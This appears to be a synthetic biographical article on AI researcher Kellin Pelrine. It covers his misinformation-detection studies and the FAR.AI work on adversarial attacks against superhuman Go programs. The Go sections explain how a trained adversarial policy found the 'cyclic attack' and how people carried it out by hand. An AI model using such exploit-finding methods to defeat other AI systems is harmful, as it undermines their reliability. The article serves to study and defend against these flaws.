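# Kellin Pelrine: from misinformation research at McGill and Mila to AI safety testing at FAR.AI

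## Education, start-ups and first research on misinformation, to 2022

Kellin Pelrine is an American artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who works on the safety of AI systems and their use against misinformation. He became known in February 2023 for beating a top program at the board game Go by exploiting a flaw that another computer had found. The American Go E-Journal's *Man beats machine in human victory over AI* (2023) relayed the story from the Financial Times. By 2026 he was Head of Technology, Frontier Safety, at FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. His earlier research was on false stories on social media, particularly whether methods for detecting them worked as well as their published scores suggested.

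### Education and start-ups

Pelrine came to AI from economics and mathematics. He holds a master's degree in applied mathematics from the University of Colorado Boulder and another in economics from Yale. His entry in The Org, a business directory, also lists a bachelor's degree in economics and mathematics from Colorado and a machine learning course at Springboard, an online school. His biographies give no dates for these.

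He also co-founded three companies. Machine Learning Sports developed a system for recommending pitches, presumably in baseball. Mutual, where Pelrine was chief scientist, set out to build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) for several industries. Stitch, where he was chief technology officer, worked on a graphical interface for large language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to continue, classify or produce text. These descriptions are second-hand, from The Org. Pelrine himself describes only Stitch, as "a visual interface for LMMs", which usually means large multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The biographies mention no customers, investors or sales, so it is hard to say how far the companies got.

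Their timing is uncertain too. FAR.AI's profile page, *Kellin Pelrine*, puts the start-ups before his time at FAR.AI. Pelrine's biography on his own website, written while he was a doctoral candidate, lists Stitch and an advisory role at FAR.AI as current jobs, and only Mutual and Machine Learning Sports as past ones. The Org also shows Stitch overlapping with his work for FAR.AI, which it dates from December 2022. *Kellin Pelrine*, a profile by the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, lists all three companies as past work while he was still finishing his doctorate. Most likely, Stitch overlapped with the advisory role, and FAR.AI counts his time there from when he joined the staff.

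### The doctorate and the Complex Data Lab

Pelrine began his doctorate in 2020 at McGill University in Montreal and at Mila, Quebec's AI institute. Rabbany, a computer scientist at McGill, lists him on her home page as a student from 2020 to 2025, supervised jointly with Jean-François Godbout. Godbout, a political scientist at the Université de Montréal, studies disinformation and political polarisation on social media, according to his page at Mila.

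Reihaneh Rabbany heads McGill's Complex Data Lab. By "complex" she means data that is "often interconnected, evolving, and hard to label". Social media data is all three, because users link to one another, the subjects change from week to week, and nobody can check millions of posts by hand. The lab develops methods for such data, including ways to learn from networks and from partly wrong labels. Its students have applied these methods to trolls, automated accounts and escort advertisements that may point to human trafficking.

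Misinformation detection, the use of a model to judge whether a claim, article or post is false or misleading, gave computer science and political science a reason to work together. A computer scientist can build the classifier, but deciding what counts as a misleading post or a partisan user takes knowledge of politics. Political scientists draw conclusions about whole electorates from a classifier's output, so its errors carry over into their findings. Rabbany describes designing methods "closely with domain experts", and the Complex Data Lab has members from McGill, the Université de Montréal and Mila.

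Pelrine lists several scholarships that paid for the work: a Doctoral Training Scholarship from the Fonds de Recherche du Québec (the province's research funder); a Doctoral Excellence Scholarship from IVADO (a Montreal research consortium for AI); and eight awards and fellowships from McGill. He says he cares about "more realistic data, more comprehensive experiments, and deeper understanding" as much as about new methods, and his papers from these years reflect these priorities.

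### Simple models against elaborate ones

By 2020 researchers had proposed many specialised misinformation detectors. Some traced how a rumour passes from user to user. Others combined a tweet's text with its replies, the profiles of people who spread it, or images and a database of facts. Their designers often compared them with text classifiers several years old.

In *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection*, Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany (2021) used stronger baselines, the simple methods that a new one ought to beat. They chose nine language models that anyone could download, of a kind that had by then become standard elsewhere in text processing. They fine-tuned each model, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of tweets with labels such as "true" and "false". A single added layer turned the model's representation of a tweet into a label. They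 did not adjust the training settings to suit each model, and they ran most experiments five times and averaged the scores.

The nine models differed widely in size. BERT-Tiny has 4 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), BERT has 110 million, RoBERTa 355 million and the Funnel Transformer 468 million. Two of the other models had already been trained on tweets, BERTweet on hundreds of millions and COVID-Twitter-BERT on tens of millions.

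For test material the three used collections that other researchers already relied on:

- PHEME holds 6,425 tweets about nine news events, which a journalist sorted into rumours and non-rumours while the stories were developing. Pelrine and his co-authors divided it in five different ways, to match five earlier set-ups.
- Twitter15 and Twitter16 hold 1,490 and 818 tweets, some connected with stories on fact-checking websites and some random.
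- FakeNewsNet holds articles checked by PolitiFact, which covers politics, or GossipCop, which covered celebrities, along with some 1.7 million related tweets.
- WNUT-2020 concerns a neighbouring task, finding tweets with useful information about COVID-19 cases.

They dropped a sixth dataset, CoAID, because nearly every model scored above 95 out of 100 on most ways of splitting the data, which made it little use for comparing models.

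All the results are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual cases it identifies. The macro version averages the score over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A perfect score is 100. The table shows eight of the twelve settings.

| Test | Best earlier method | RoBERTa | BERT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME, true or false | 82.5 | 93.2 | 81.6 |
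| PHEME, true, false or unverified | 66.7 | 87.7 | 67.3 |
| PHEME, event absent from training | 51.3 | 29.0 | 36.5 |
| GossipCop | 85.0 | 92.8 | 86.5 |
| PolitiFact | 92.8 | 86.7 | 85.3 |
| Twitter15, four labels | 91.0 | 81.8 | 54.6 |
| Twitter16, four labels | 92.4 | 84.8 | 48.8 |
| Twitter16, true or false | 75.9 | 95.7 | 77.8 |

RoBERTa beat the best earlier method in seven of the twelve settings, twice by about 20 points. Even BERT-Tiny did slightly better than the best earlier method in three. The earlier scores came from other groups' papers, and the test tweets may have differed even where the splits had the same proportions, so a gap of a point or two means little, but a gap of 20 points does matter. Some elaborate detectors had looked good mainly because their designers had compared them with weak baselines.

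The more elaborate methods still had an advantage in one of the PHEME tests, for which Pelrine and his co-authors trained the models on four news events and tested them on a fifth, the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. Every language model did badly, and the best earlier method scored far higher, though at 51.3 it was hardly reliable either. The language models probably overfitted, learning words that go with false stories about the training events but don't help with a new one. A plain language model could therefore work well for tracking a known conspiracy theory, but not for catching the first false reports about a new disaster.

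The paper also reports a problem with the test data that casts doubt on both simple and elaborate methods. Every tweet has an identification number whose first digits depend on when the user posted it. Pelrine and his co-authors trained a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, on only the first two or three digits, without any of the tweet's text. Guessing at random among four labels would score about 25. With three digits, the random forest scored 80.1 on Twitter15, higher than six of the nine language models, including BERT. The abstract calls the Twitter16 result state of the art, but the body of the paper describes it as only approaching that level.

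The explanation is how people assembled the collections. If the false tweets come mostly from one period and the harmless ones from another, the date predicts the label, and so does any word that was popular at the time. No tweet in Twitter15 or Twitter16 that mentioned "Clinton" or "Trump" had the label "true". In Twitter16 the word "steve" strongly predicted "false", because the collection contained a dozen copies of one false tweet about Steve Jobs and five near-copies. A detector can score well on such data by learning these accidental patterns, and then fail on new data.

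The same check found less of a problem in other datasets. Predictions from two digits scored 77.3 on PolitiFact, where chance is about 50, and no better than chance on WNUT-2020. Pelrine and his co-authors proposed that anyone publishing a new dataset run the digit test first. Where the test shows a problem, they suggested replacing the genuine tweets with others from the same weeks as the false ones, since genuine tweets are easier to find. That would remove the clue in the date but not necessarily the one in "steve". The problem extends beyond these datasets, and *Truth over Tricks* (2025) again measured how far detectors rely on shortcuts, this time including sentiment, style and topic.

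All this predates ChatGPT. Large language models have since made believable falsehoods easier to produce, as Brooks (2025) pointed out in *Reihaneh Rabbany, Mila*. Researchers now also use them to look up evidence for a claim, whereas the 2021 models could only classify its wording.

### Networks and party affiliation

Pelrine and the lab next applied the same suspicion to networks. A dynamic graph records links that appear over time, such as emails between colleagues, flights between airports or votes that two members of parliament cast the same way. In link prediction, a program must predict whether a given pair will be linked at a given moment. By 2022 the leading methods scored almost perfectly on most standard tests.

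In *Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction* (2022), Poursafaei, Huang and colleagues, with Pelrine as third author, suspected that the tests were too easy. Half the pairs in such a test are real links and half are false ones, which researchers usually generated at random. Two random members of a large network have almost certainly never been in contact, whereas real links tend to recur. The group therefore wrote EdgeBank, a program that does no learning. It stores a list of past links and predicts a link only for pairs on that list.

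EdgeBank beat four of the five leading methods on a record of which users listened to which songs on the music service LastFM. It scored 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only CAWN did better, with 0.97. The group then drew the false pairs from links that had existed earlier but were absent at the moment being tested, and CAWN fell to 0.40, worse than guessing. The harder test is closer to what a user would want to know, such as whether a regular commuter flight will run this week rather than whether a plane will fly between the North and South Poles. Results varied a good deal among the thirteen networks in the study, and CAWN kept a clear lead on some of them, so the results mainly show that the old test was a poor way to identify good methods, rather than that the leading methods were bad.

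The third project involved the political scientists more directly. Studies of polarisation or of who spreads false news often begin by sorting social media users into parties, using whatever method is available. In *Party Prediction for Twitter*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) showed that the choice of method can greatly affect the results. Published accuracies ranged from 66 to 97 per cent. When the group deliberately mislabelled users to imitate that range, a common measure of polarisation was roughly half as large at the lowest accuracy as at the highest, so a study with a poor classifier could make the public look much less divided than it is.

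The paper appeared at a conference in 2024, but its main data come from the months around the 2020 US election and cover about 14,000 users. Two graduate students in political science read 2,000 profiles and sorted them into Democrats and Republicans, and a third settled their disagreements. The group compared close to forty methods based on the text of tweets, the accounts people follow, or what they like and retweet.

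Label propagation, one of the simplest methods, starts from users whose party is known and passes the label to users who retweet them or whom they retweet. It was right for 97.2 per cent of users, against 97.8 per cent for the best method, a language model specially trained on political news. It ran in one second, while fine-tuning and running the text models took at least six and a half hours. It also needed only tweets, which Twitter at the time released far faster than lists of followers.

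These figures somewhat overstate how well all the methods work, because the comparison covered only users who were active in every way the methods required. On a broader set, label propagation dropped to 95.7 per cent, and about one user in eleven had no retweets for it to use. All the users had also put a word such as "conservative" or "progressive" in their profile. People who don't mention politics in their profiles may well be harder to classify.

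## Joining FAR.AI and beating Go programs, 2022 to 2024

While still working on his doctorate, Pelrine joined a research project on programs that play the board game Go. Computers had been ahead of people at Go since 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. The researchers wanted to know whether a program that almost never lost could still have a weakness that an opponent could exploit every time.

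FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the project, started in July 2022, according to its end-of-year review, *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023). By December 2023 it had about a dozen staff, 13 academic papers and a shared office for 40 people working on AI safety. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, had already studied this kind of weakness at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2020 he and several colleagues trained programs to make simulated humanoid robots lose a contest. The robots were less capable than humans, so the experiment didn't show whether a more capable system would be harder to defeat this way. KataGo, an open-source Go program stronger than AlphaGo, was a much harder test.

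The Org lists Pelrine as starting at FAR.AI in December 2022. That fits the other evidence, since the team told KataGo's developers about the flaw that month and FAR.AI places his first win over KataGo in 2022. But he was an advisor and not yet an employee. As late as June 2024, a funding statement lists Gleave and two other co-authors as FAR.AI employees, while IVADO and the Quebec research fund supported Pelrine.

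A program can win thousands of games without anyone understanding how, so the team needed a strong player to find the move where KataGo went wrong and to judge whether a person could set the same trap. Pelrine had taught Go for a living and had twice represented the United States. The American Go E-Journal's *"Youthful" U.S. WMSG Team Announced* (2012) lists him in the youth event at that year's World Mind Sports Games in Lille, France. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that he was one level below the top amateur ranking.

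### How the attack works

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills them all, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The game ends when both players pass.

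KataGo chooses its moves in two steps. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then plays out possible continuations. Each position the search examines is called a visit, so more visits per move mean stronger play and a longer wait. KataGo learned by playing against itself.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) changed that method to produce a specialist. Their program played against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. The program trained only on its own moves, because otherwise it would have learned to imitate KataGo, and when it looked ahead it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It started from random play, so the team first set it against early, weak versions of KataGo with no search. Whenever the program won often enough, they moved it on to a later version or gave KataGo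 more visits.

The first flaw it found was a scoring technicality. The program secured one corner, scattered a few stones through KataGo's much larger territory and passed. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passed too, which ended the game. Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were lost and KataGo had won, but under the computer scoring rules those stones prevented KataGo from counting the territory around them. The program won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search.

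Go players objected that this was no real victory. Commenting on a newsletter post by Gary Marcus, a team member agreed that the attack "would not win under typical human play". Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) argued in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that the attack was still worth reporting, because KataGo had trained mostly under the rules used in these games and had learned Go only from its training. The team then barred KataGo from passing while that could affect a game's result. The attacking program lost all 1,000 of its next test games, and the team retrained it.

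This time it found what the team called the cyclic attack. The program places a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones link up into a ring. The program then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe and plays elsewhere. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

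With this attack, the program won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The program still won 72 per cent of 50 games at 10 million visits, when KataGo needs more than an hour per move on good home hardware. Training the program took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

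It was still a weak Go player. Tony Wang, one of the paper's two lead authors and a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. It had no accurate model of its human opponents, which may have weakened its play, but there is an enormous gap between losing to novices and beating a program that defeats professionals. It must have been exploiting a particular fault in that program.

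David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested a cause in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each point on the board exchanges information only with its neighbours in each layer. Such a network could count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. This works on a chain with two ends, but on a ring the total can keep going round and count the same liberties two or three times, so the group looks safer than it is. Wu guessed that large rings occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, too rarely for KataGo to learn a better method from its own games. As evidence, he pointed out that KataGo's error usually disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even if the inner group stayed surrounded. He was over 70 per cent confident in his explanation.

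### Pelrine's games

Pelrine studied the attacking program's game records and carried out the attack himself, with no computer help during play. He had to set up the inner group, surround the ring, and complete the capture before the opposing program began to defend. He also had to keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. In a published win over KataGo at 100,000 visits, his inner group was in place by move 36 and he had surrounded the ring by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210.

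*Human games*, a page on the project's website, and the paper give these results:

| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | Ordinary games on KGS | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Head starts of 3, 5 and 9 stones for the bot | Won at each handicap |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits | Won |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | Won |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 |

JBXKata005 ran a customised version of KataGo and had no connection to the research team. It was ranked 9 dan on KGS and was the strongest bot available there at the time. Pelrine still captured the ring in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. The nine-stone game is the most striking because the bot began with nine stones on the board. A top human player with that advantage would beat practically any opponent, human or computer.

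Leela Zero is a separate open-source program, so the wins against it showed that the fault was not unique to KataGo. The attacking program, which had trained only against KataGo, won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against another program, ELF OpenGo. Pelrine's 6 of 9 came at a lower search setting, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, he had probably learned the general idea, whereas the program had also learned sequences that worked against KataGo in particular. The wins at 100,000 visits show that the attack can work at that level, but not how reliably, because they come without a count of attempts.

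Other players soon repeated the attack, including against the Chinese program FineArt. The attack did not always require an expert. In RobertJasiek's thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* on the forum Life in 19x19, a user mentioned a 5-kyu player, a middling amateur, who had reported succeeding two months earlier.

### The press and the Senate

The Financial Times broke the story in February 2023, and other outlets based their accounts on its report. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* quotes Pelrine as saying that the tactic is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn. He also said that a human would find the danger on the board "quite easy to spot." Gleave called the system "surprisingly easy" to exploit, according to TheArticle's *Can this be true?*.

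News reports omitted or misstated several details. Engadget, Vice and PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* all reported that KataGo lost the 14 games, but didn't mention that it was a customised version on a public server. Engadget and Vice described a loop of stones that Pelrine built around his opponent, but left out the more important loop that his opponent had built around him. The Financial Times called the flaw "previously unknown", but Wu wrote in the Life in 19x19 thread that people had first noticed KataGo's trouble with rings in about 2020 or 2021. He had tested other programs then and found the same errors. A way to use the flaw to win games does seem to have been new.

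The newspaper also said that most widely used AI systems, including ChatGPT, share the weakness. That is true only in the broad sense that people can find inputs that make these systems fail. Pelrine began studying such failures in language models later that year.

Pelrine writes on his website that his research "has also been cited in the US Senate", but he gives no document, date or speaker. The most likely source is Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the Go paper, though this is only a guess. Russell (2023) testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in July and sent the Senate's AI forum a further *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* that December. The claim rests on Pelrine's own account, and FAR.AI's profile of him instead mentions citations in "national AI strategy".

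### Was KataGo still superhuman?

The LessWrong post took its title from the view that a program is not superhuman if strong amateurs can beat it at will. One commenter found this misleading, arguing that people had carried out a plan that took a large amount of computing power to find, rather than outplaying KataGo unaided. The post's author replied that a chess player who prepares with a computer and wins by exploiting a hole in Magnus Carlsen's favourite opening has still beaten Carlsen. The commenter answered that if the player had found the winning line by querying a simulation of Carlsen millions of times, it would be borderline whether that counted as beating him.

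Gleave and colleagues kept the word "superhuman" but limited what it covers. They say a system can surpass top professionals in ordinary play and still do worse than an amateur in certain positions. This seems the better description, because KataGo's strength in normal games and its fault are both real. Much of the dispute is over whether "superhuman" refers to a program's usual play or its worst.

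The objection about access is more substantial. To train their program, Wang and colleagues had to be able to submit any position to KataGo's network and see its output, but they never used its internal parameters. They replied that anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access, which is true of all open-source Go programs and some commercial ones. They also assumed that KataGo stayed fixed during training. Pelrine's games weaken the objection further. Finding the flaw had taken privileged access and a great deal of computing, but he needed neither to beat JBXKata005. He used a method learned from games against a different version.

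The commenter who objected to the post's title also suspected at first that the problem was confined to KataGo, but withdrew the point after a member of the team replied. The team member pointed out that the attacking program won 3.5 per cent of its games against ELF OpenGo although it loses to beginners, and that a person who won that often against the world's top player would be among the best 250 or so in the world.

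Pelrine helped test whether more search would fix the weakness. The team's expert player picked ten lost games and found the last position in each from which KataGo could have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten at the original 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight at 500,000. However, programs trained against deeper searches set traps that KataGo had to look further ahead to avoid. In a sample of 25 games, the decisive mistake came on average 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games against shallower searches. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost at a million, and it still chose a losing move every time.

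### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers had started working on a fix in December 2022. They set a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, to start from positions that already contained a ring. Wu said in the Life in 19x19 thread that the latest network had improved a lot but was "probably still quite exploitable".

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Pelrine jointly advised the project with Wang and Gleave. He also analysed the games and reproduced attacks by hand.

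After extra practice, KataGo no longer lost to the original attacking program, but programs trained further against the repaired version could still beat it. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports that a new attacker won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27 per cent at 65,536. KataGo's developer then added positions from the newer attacks to the practice games, but the team trained another program that beat the May 2024 network with a larger, oblong ring.

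| KataGo network | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, before the repair | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The attackers differ from network to network, so the later rise doesn't prove that KataGo got worse. By May 2024 the repair had made the flaw harder to exploit but had not removed it. The team also found an unrelated fault in the December 2023 network. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids this. The attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search.

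For their second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the attacking program, then the attacking program against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo reliably beat all the attackers it had trained against. The last attacker, trained after the final KataGo, won 42 per cent of games against it at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker that had seen none of the intermediate versions won 81 per cent at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Most of the attackers used rings that differed in size or in the shape of the inner group. A person who understands one ring can easily defend against the others, but KataGo had to learn them more or less case by case.

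The third defence tested Wu's explanation by replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. The team trained it from scratch on its own games until it could win two of three games against professionals. An attacker adapted to it won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, so convolution can't be the whole cause. The experiment didn't rule out the other half of Wu's explanation, that programs practising against themselves rarely meet large rings. Tseng and colleagues also came to suspect self-play.

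In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against known ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore proposed either finding faster ways to generate varied attacks, so that a program could train against many more of them, or replacing self-play with methods that expose a program to a wider range of opponents.

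## Mentoring in SPAR and finishing the doctorate, 2023 to 2025

During the Go project, Pelrine kept working on misinformation, increasingly with large teams of students and early-career researchers. Some joined through the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), where mentors lead part-time AI safety projects.

### How SPAR works

The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students, a student group, started SPAR in spring 2023. Its organisers thought AI safety had plenty of introductory courses but few openings for good students who wanted to go on to research. Similar programs at single universities had struggled to find enough organisers and mentors, so SPAR planned to share administration among several universities and welcomed graduate students as mentors. Each mentor decided how many people to take and how to choose them.

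The first round had 12 researchers and 38 participants. Pelrine, whom the organisers listed under FAR AI, supervised the project "Detecting and Correcting for Misinformation in Large Datasets". Most of the other projects dealt with the inner workings of AI models or the goals they learn, so his was unusual in addressing a present-day social problem.

SPAR later moved online, and Kairos, an organisation that trains people for AI safety work, took it over. Mentees volunteer for three months, typically 5 to 20 hours a week, and must write midterm and final reports, according to *Mentor*, a listing on the Effective Altruism website. The program offered 46 projects in spring 2025 (*Apply now to SPAR*) and about 130 a year later (*SPAR Spring 2026*).

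### GPT-4 and statements without context

The first round soon led to a paper, *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023), in which Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues thanked Berkeley SPAR for helping to "connect collaborators and start the project". They didn't say which authors came through the program, but three of the eight were at universities in Eindhoven, Pennsylvania and Florence.

The group asked whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, could judge political statements better than the smaller models that had done well in Pelrine's 2021 study. GPT-4 and its scores are long out of date, but the problems the group found in the test data don't depend on which model is tested.

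The first test used LIAR, a standard collection of nearly 13,000 statements with verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The group gave GPT-4 only the statement and asked for a truthfulness score from 0 to 100. GPT-4 was right 68.2 per cent of the time, against 66.7 per cent for the best of the smaller models. That narrow lead depended on the group moving the cutoff between false and true from 50 to 71, which suited LIAR better. With a simpler prompt that asked for 0 or 1, accuracy fell from 66.5 per cent in the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 56.0 per cent in the June version.

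GPT-4's advantage was clearer on unfamiliar material. On CT-FAN-22, another collection, it scored 67.8 per cent in English, while RoBERTa, one of the smaller models, scored 47.5 per cent after training on LIAR. In German, GPT-4 scored 57.6 per cent, compared with 42.7 per cent for the best earlier method, even though GPT-4's instructions were in English.

GPT-4's training data might have included LIAR's verdicts. The group therefore built LIAR-New from 1,957 statements that PolitiFact had checked from late September 2021 onwards, after the period covered by most of GPT-4's training data. Two of the authors translated every statement into French. Three annotators then marked whether a reader could judge each statement as it stood. They labelled 927 "possible", 581 "hard" and 449 "impossible". Their example of an impossible statement is "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can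 check without knowing which senator.

The table gives macro F1 scores. In the last column, GPT-4 could answer 0.5 if it was uncertain or the statement lacked context, and the score covers only the statements on which it gave a verdict.

| LIAR-New statements | RoBERTa | GPT-4 | GPT-4, free to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 57.3 | 73.7 | 75.1 |
| Hard | 60.9 | 68.8 | 78.4 |
| Impossible | 71.5 | 58.5 | 70.4 |
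| All | 64.0 | 68.8 | 76.8 |

RoBERTa did best on the statements that nobody could judge. It had probably learned what wording PolitiFact tends to mark as false, a shortcut much like those in the 2021 study. GPT-4 did worse the less context it had, as one would expect of a model that relies on knowledge of the subject.

GPT-4 abstained on 906 statements, nearly half, and 658 of these were hard or impossible. It scored higher on the rest partly because abstaining removed difficult cases, though it still gave verdicts on about 140 impossible statements. On LIAR it abstained about three-quarters of the time and was right on 82.2 per cent of the remainder. A fact-checker that answers one question in four has limited use, but Pelrine and his co-authors argued that a wrong verdict can do more harm than no verdict.

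They also gave GPT-4 the PolitiFact article about each statement, with the final verdict removed. This raised the F1 score to 90.7 with the GPT-4 version available in August 2023. A new rumour may not have such an article, but the result suggested that a lack of evidence limited GPT-4 more than poor reasoning did.

### Adding web search

The next step was to have a program find the evidence itself. Pelrine supervised this work, which Tian, Yu and colleagues (2024) described in *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection*. They again thanked Berkeley SPAR, this time for funding as well as for connecting collaborators.

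Their system uses two language models. The main model has no internet access, but it can write a search query, such as one for the price of oil in June 2008. The second model searches the web and returns a summary. The main model can then send another query or give its verdict. Because the second model never receives the original statement, the main model has to break the problem into useful questions.

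The group tested the system on a sample of 588 statements from LIAR-New and averaged the macro F1 scores over five runs.

| Main model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 58.4 | 57.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 52.9 | 58.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.3 | 64.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64.1 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 version | 58.9 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version (100 statements) | 47.8 | 68.3 |

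The gain of up to 20 per cent highlighted in the abstract is the 20.5 points in the last row. The group ran that version on only 100 statements to save money, and the score with search has a margin of error of 14.5 points either way. The 12.8-point gain for the newer GPT-4 is a better guide.

The system used PolitiFact more than any other source, which raised the suspicion that it was just looking up the answers. When the group blocked the site, GPT-4's score with a different search tool fell from 70.3 to 66.9, still well above its score without search. GPT-3.5 scored about 50 when it searched Wikipedia instead of the open web, compared with 60 with web search.

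Search didn't help with statements that already had enough context, and it worsened some models' performance when the missing detail was the speaker or the place. Tian and colleagues suspected that the models found the wrong context and abandoned a correct guess that the statement was about the United States. Search also didn't help on FEVER-v2, a collection of claims based on Wikipedia, which the models had probably read in training.

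### What was wrong with the datasets

Pelrine had already found twice that standard test collections could mislead researchers. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Tian and colleagues, 2024) extended the check to the whole field. The team gathered 75 datasets and examined 45 closely, 36 of short claims and 9 of paragraphs. Pelrine managed the project and proposed each quality check. The paper appeared in August 2025 at KDD, a data mining conference, and Rabbany says it was runner-up for best paper in its track. Its acknowledgements credit Canadian funders and don't mention SPAR.

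Two of the checks looked for shortcuts. The group trained a simple classifier on only the 40 most common words in a dataset, and another on only the date or the first digits of a tweet's identification number, as in 2021. The words alone predicted the labels suspiciously well in six claims datasets and six paragraph datasets. In TruthSeeker2023, nearly all tweets that mentioned politicians were labeled "false", and only the labels for tweets about Trump varied more. A detector trained on that dataset could learn to label any tweet about politics false. In Twitter15 and Twitter16, dates again predicted the labels far better than GPT-4, which judged the tweets by their content and scored between 49 and 67.

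The third check found that unverifiable claims were a more widespread problem. Eight people read 1,230 claims from 29 datasets and judged whether anyone could verify them. All eight found at least half the claims impossible to assess without a search. Even with one, most datasets, including Pelrine's own LIAR-New, fell short of 75 per cent verifiable claims, a threshold the group called generous. Paragraphs did better because they supply more context.

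The group also questioned the scoring. Two annotators read the search system's explanations for 100 LIAR-New verdicts that disagreed with the official label. They agreed that the reasoning was valid in 55 cases and invalid in 30. In one case, PolitiFact had rated a statement false because it came with a fake video, but the statement itself was true. Accuracy scores like those in the two earlier papers therefore probably understate how well language models do, and a difference of a few points between two systems may not show that one is better.

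Thibault and colleagues tried a replacement, in which GPT-4 compared each explanation with a professional fact-check and scored the contradictions. Its scores matched the human judgements 68 per cent of the time. The annotators had agreed with each other only 60 per cent of the time before discussing their differences, but the group still didn't consider GPT-4 good enough to use as the main measure. They recommended that, before publishing, researchers read at least 25 random examples that their system got right and 25 that it got wrong.

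### The "Information Safety" project

SPAR (2025) lists Pelrine as the mentor of a spring 2025 project called "Information Safety", with seven mentees: Ardy Haroen, Luda Cohen, Kushal Dev, Sukanya Krishna, Hikaru Tsujimura, Jay Chooi and Toshali Goel. Four of them co-authored papers that year, Krishna and Cohen on a fact-checking app, and Dev and Goel on an experiment in physics teaching.

The app turned the search system into something the public could use. *Veracity* (Curtis, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2025) lists SPAR as an affiliation for Krishna and Cohen, but the program didn't start the project. Brooks had already described plans for the app in January, before the round began. A user types in a claim, and a language model determines whether to search the web. The user then sees a reliability score from 0 to 100 per cent, an explanation, and a list of sources with credibility ratings.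 The app recommends sharing the claim only if it scores above 60 per cent. Journalists and professional fact-checkers can apply for a dashboard that shows which kinds of claims people are submitting.

Curtis and colleagues made the code public, so anyone can run or change the app. They describe how it works but don't measure its accuracy or its effect on users. The score also has a problem that comes from LIAR-New, because a claim with missing context is hard to place on a scale from false to true. A careful reader may find the explanation and sources more useful than the score.

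The physics experiment did measure an effect on people. Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025), who also thanked Berkeley SPAR in *From Intuition to Understanding*, took the idea partly from earlier research in which conversations with an AI system weakened belief in conspiracy theories. Mistaken intuitions about force and motion are similarly hard to change, and the Force Concept Inventory is a well-established test for them.

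The trial involved 165 students in an introductory university course. They took a new 30-question version of the test, and a computer assigned each student at random to one of two groups. Students in both groups explained their reasoning for every wrong answer. The treatment group then discussed the question with GPT-4o, which had instructions to correct the misconception, while the control group talked with GPT-4o about a figure from the history of physics. Finally, everyone took the original test.

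| Group | Students analysed | First test | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed their mistakes | 70 | 50.7% | 73.2% |
| Discussed physics history | 71 | 51.5% | 62.7% |

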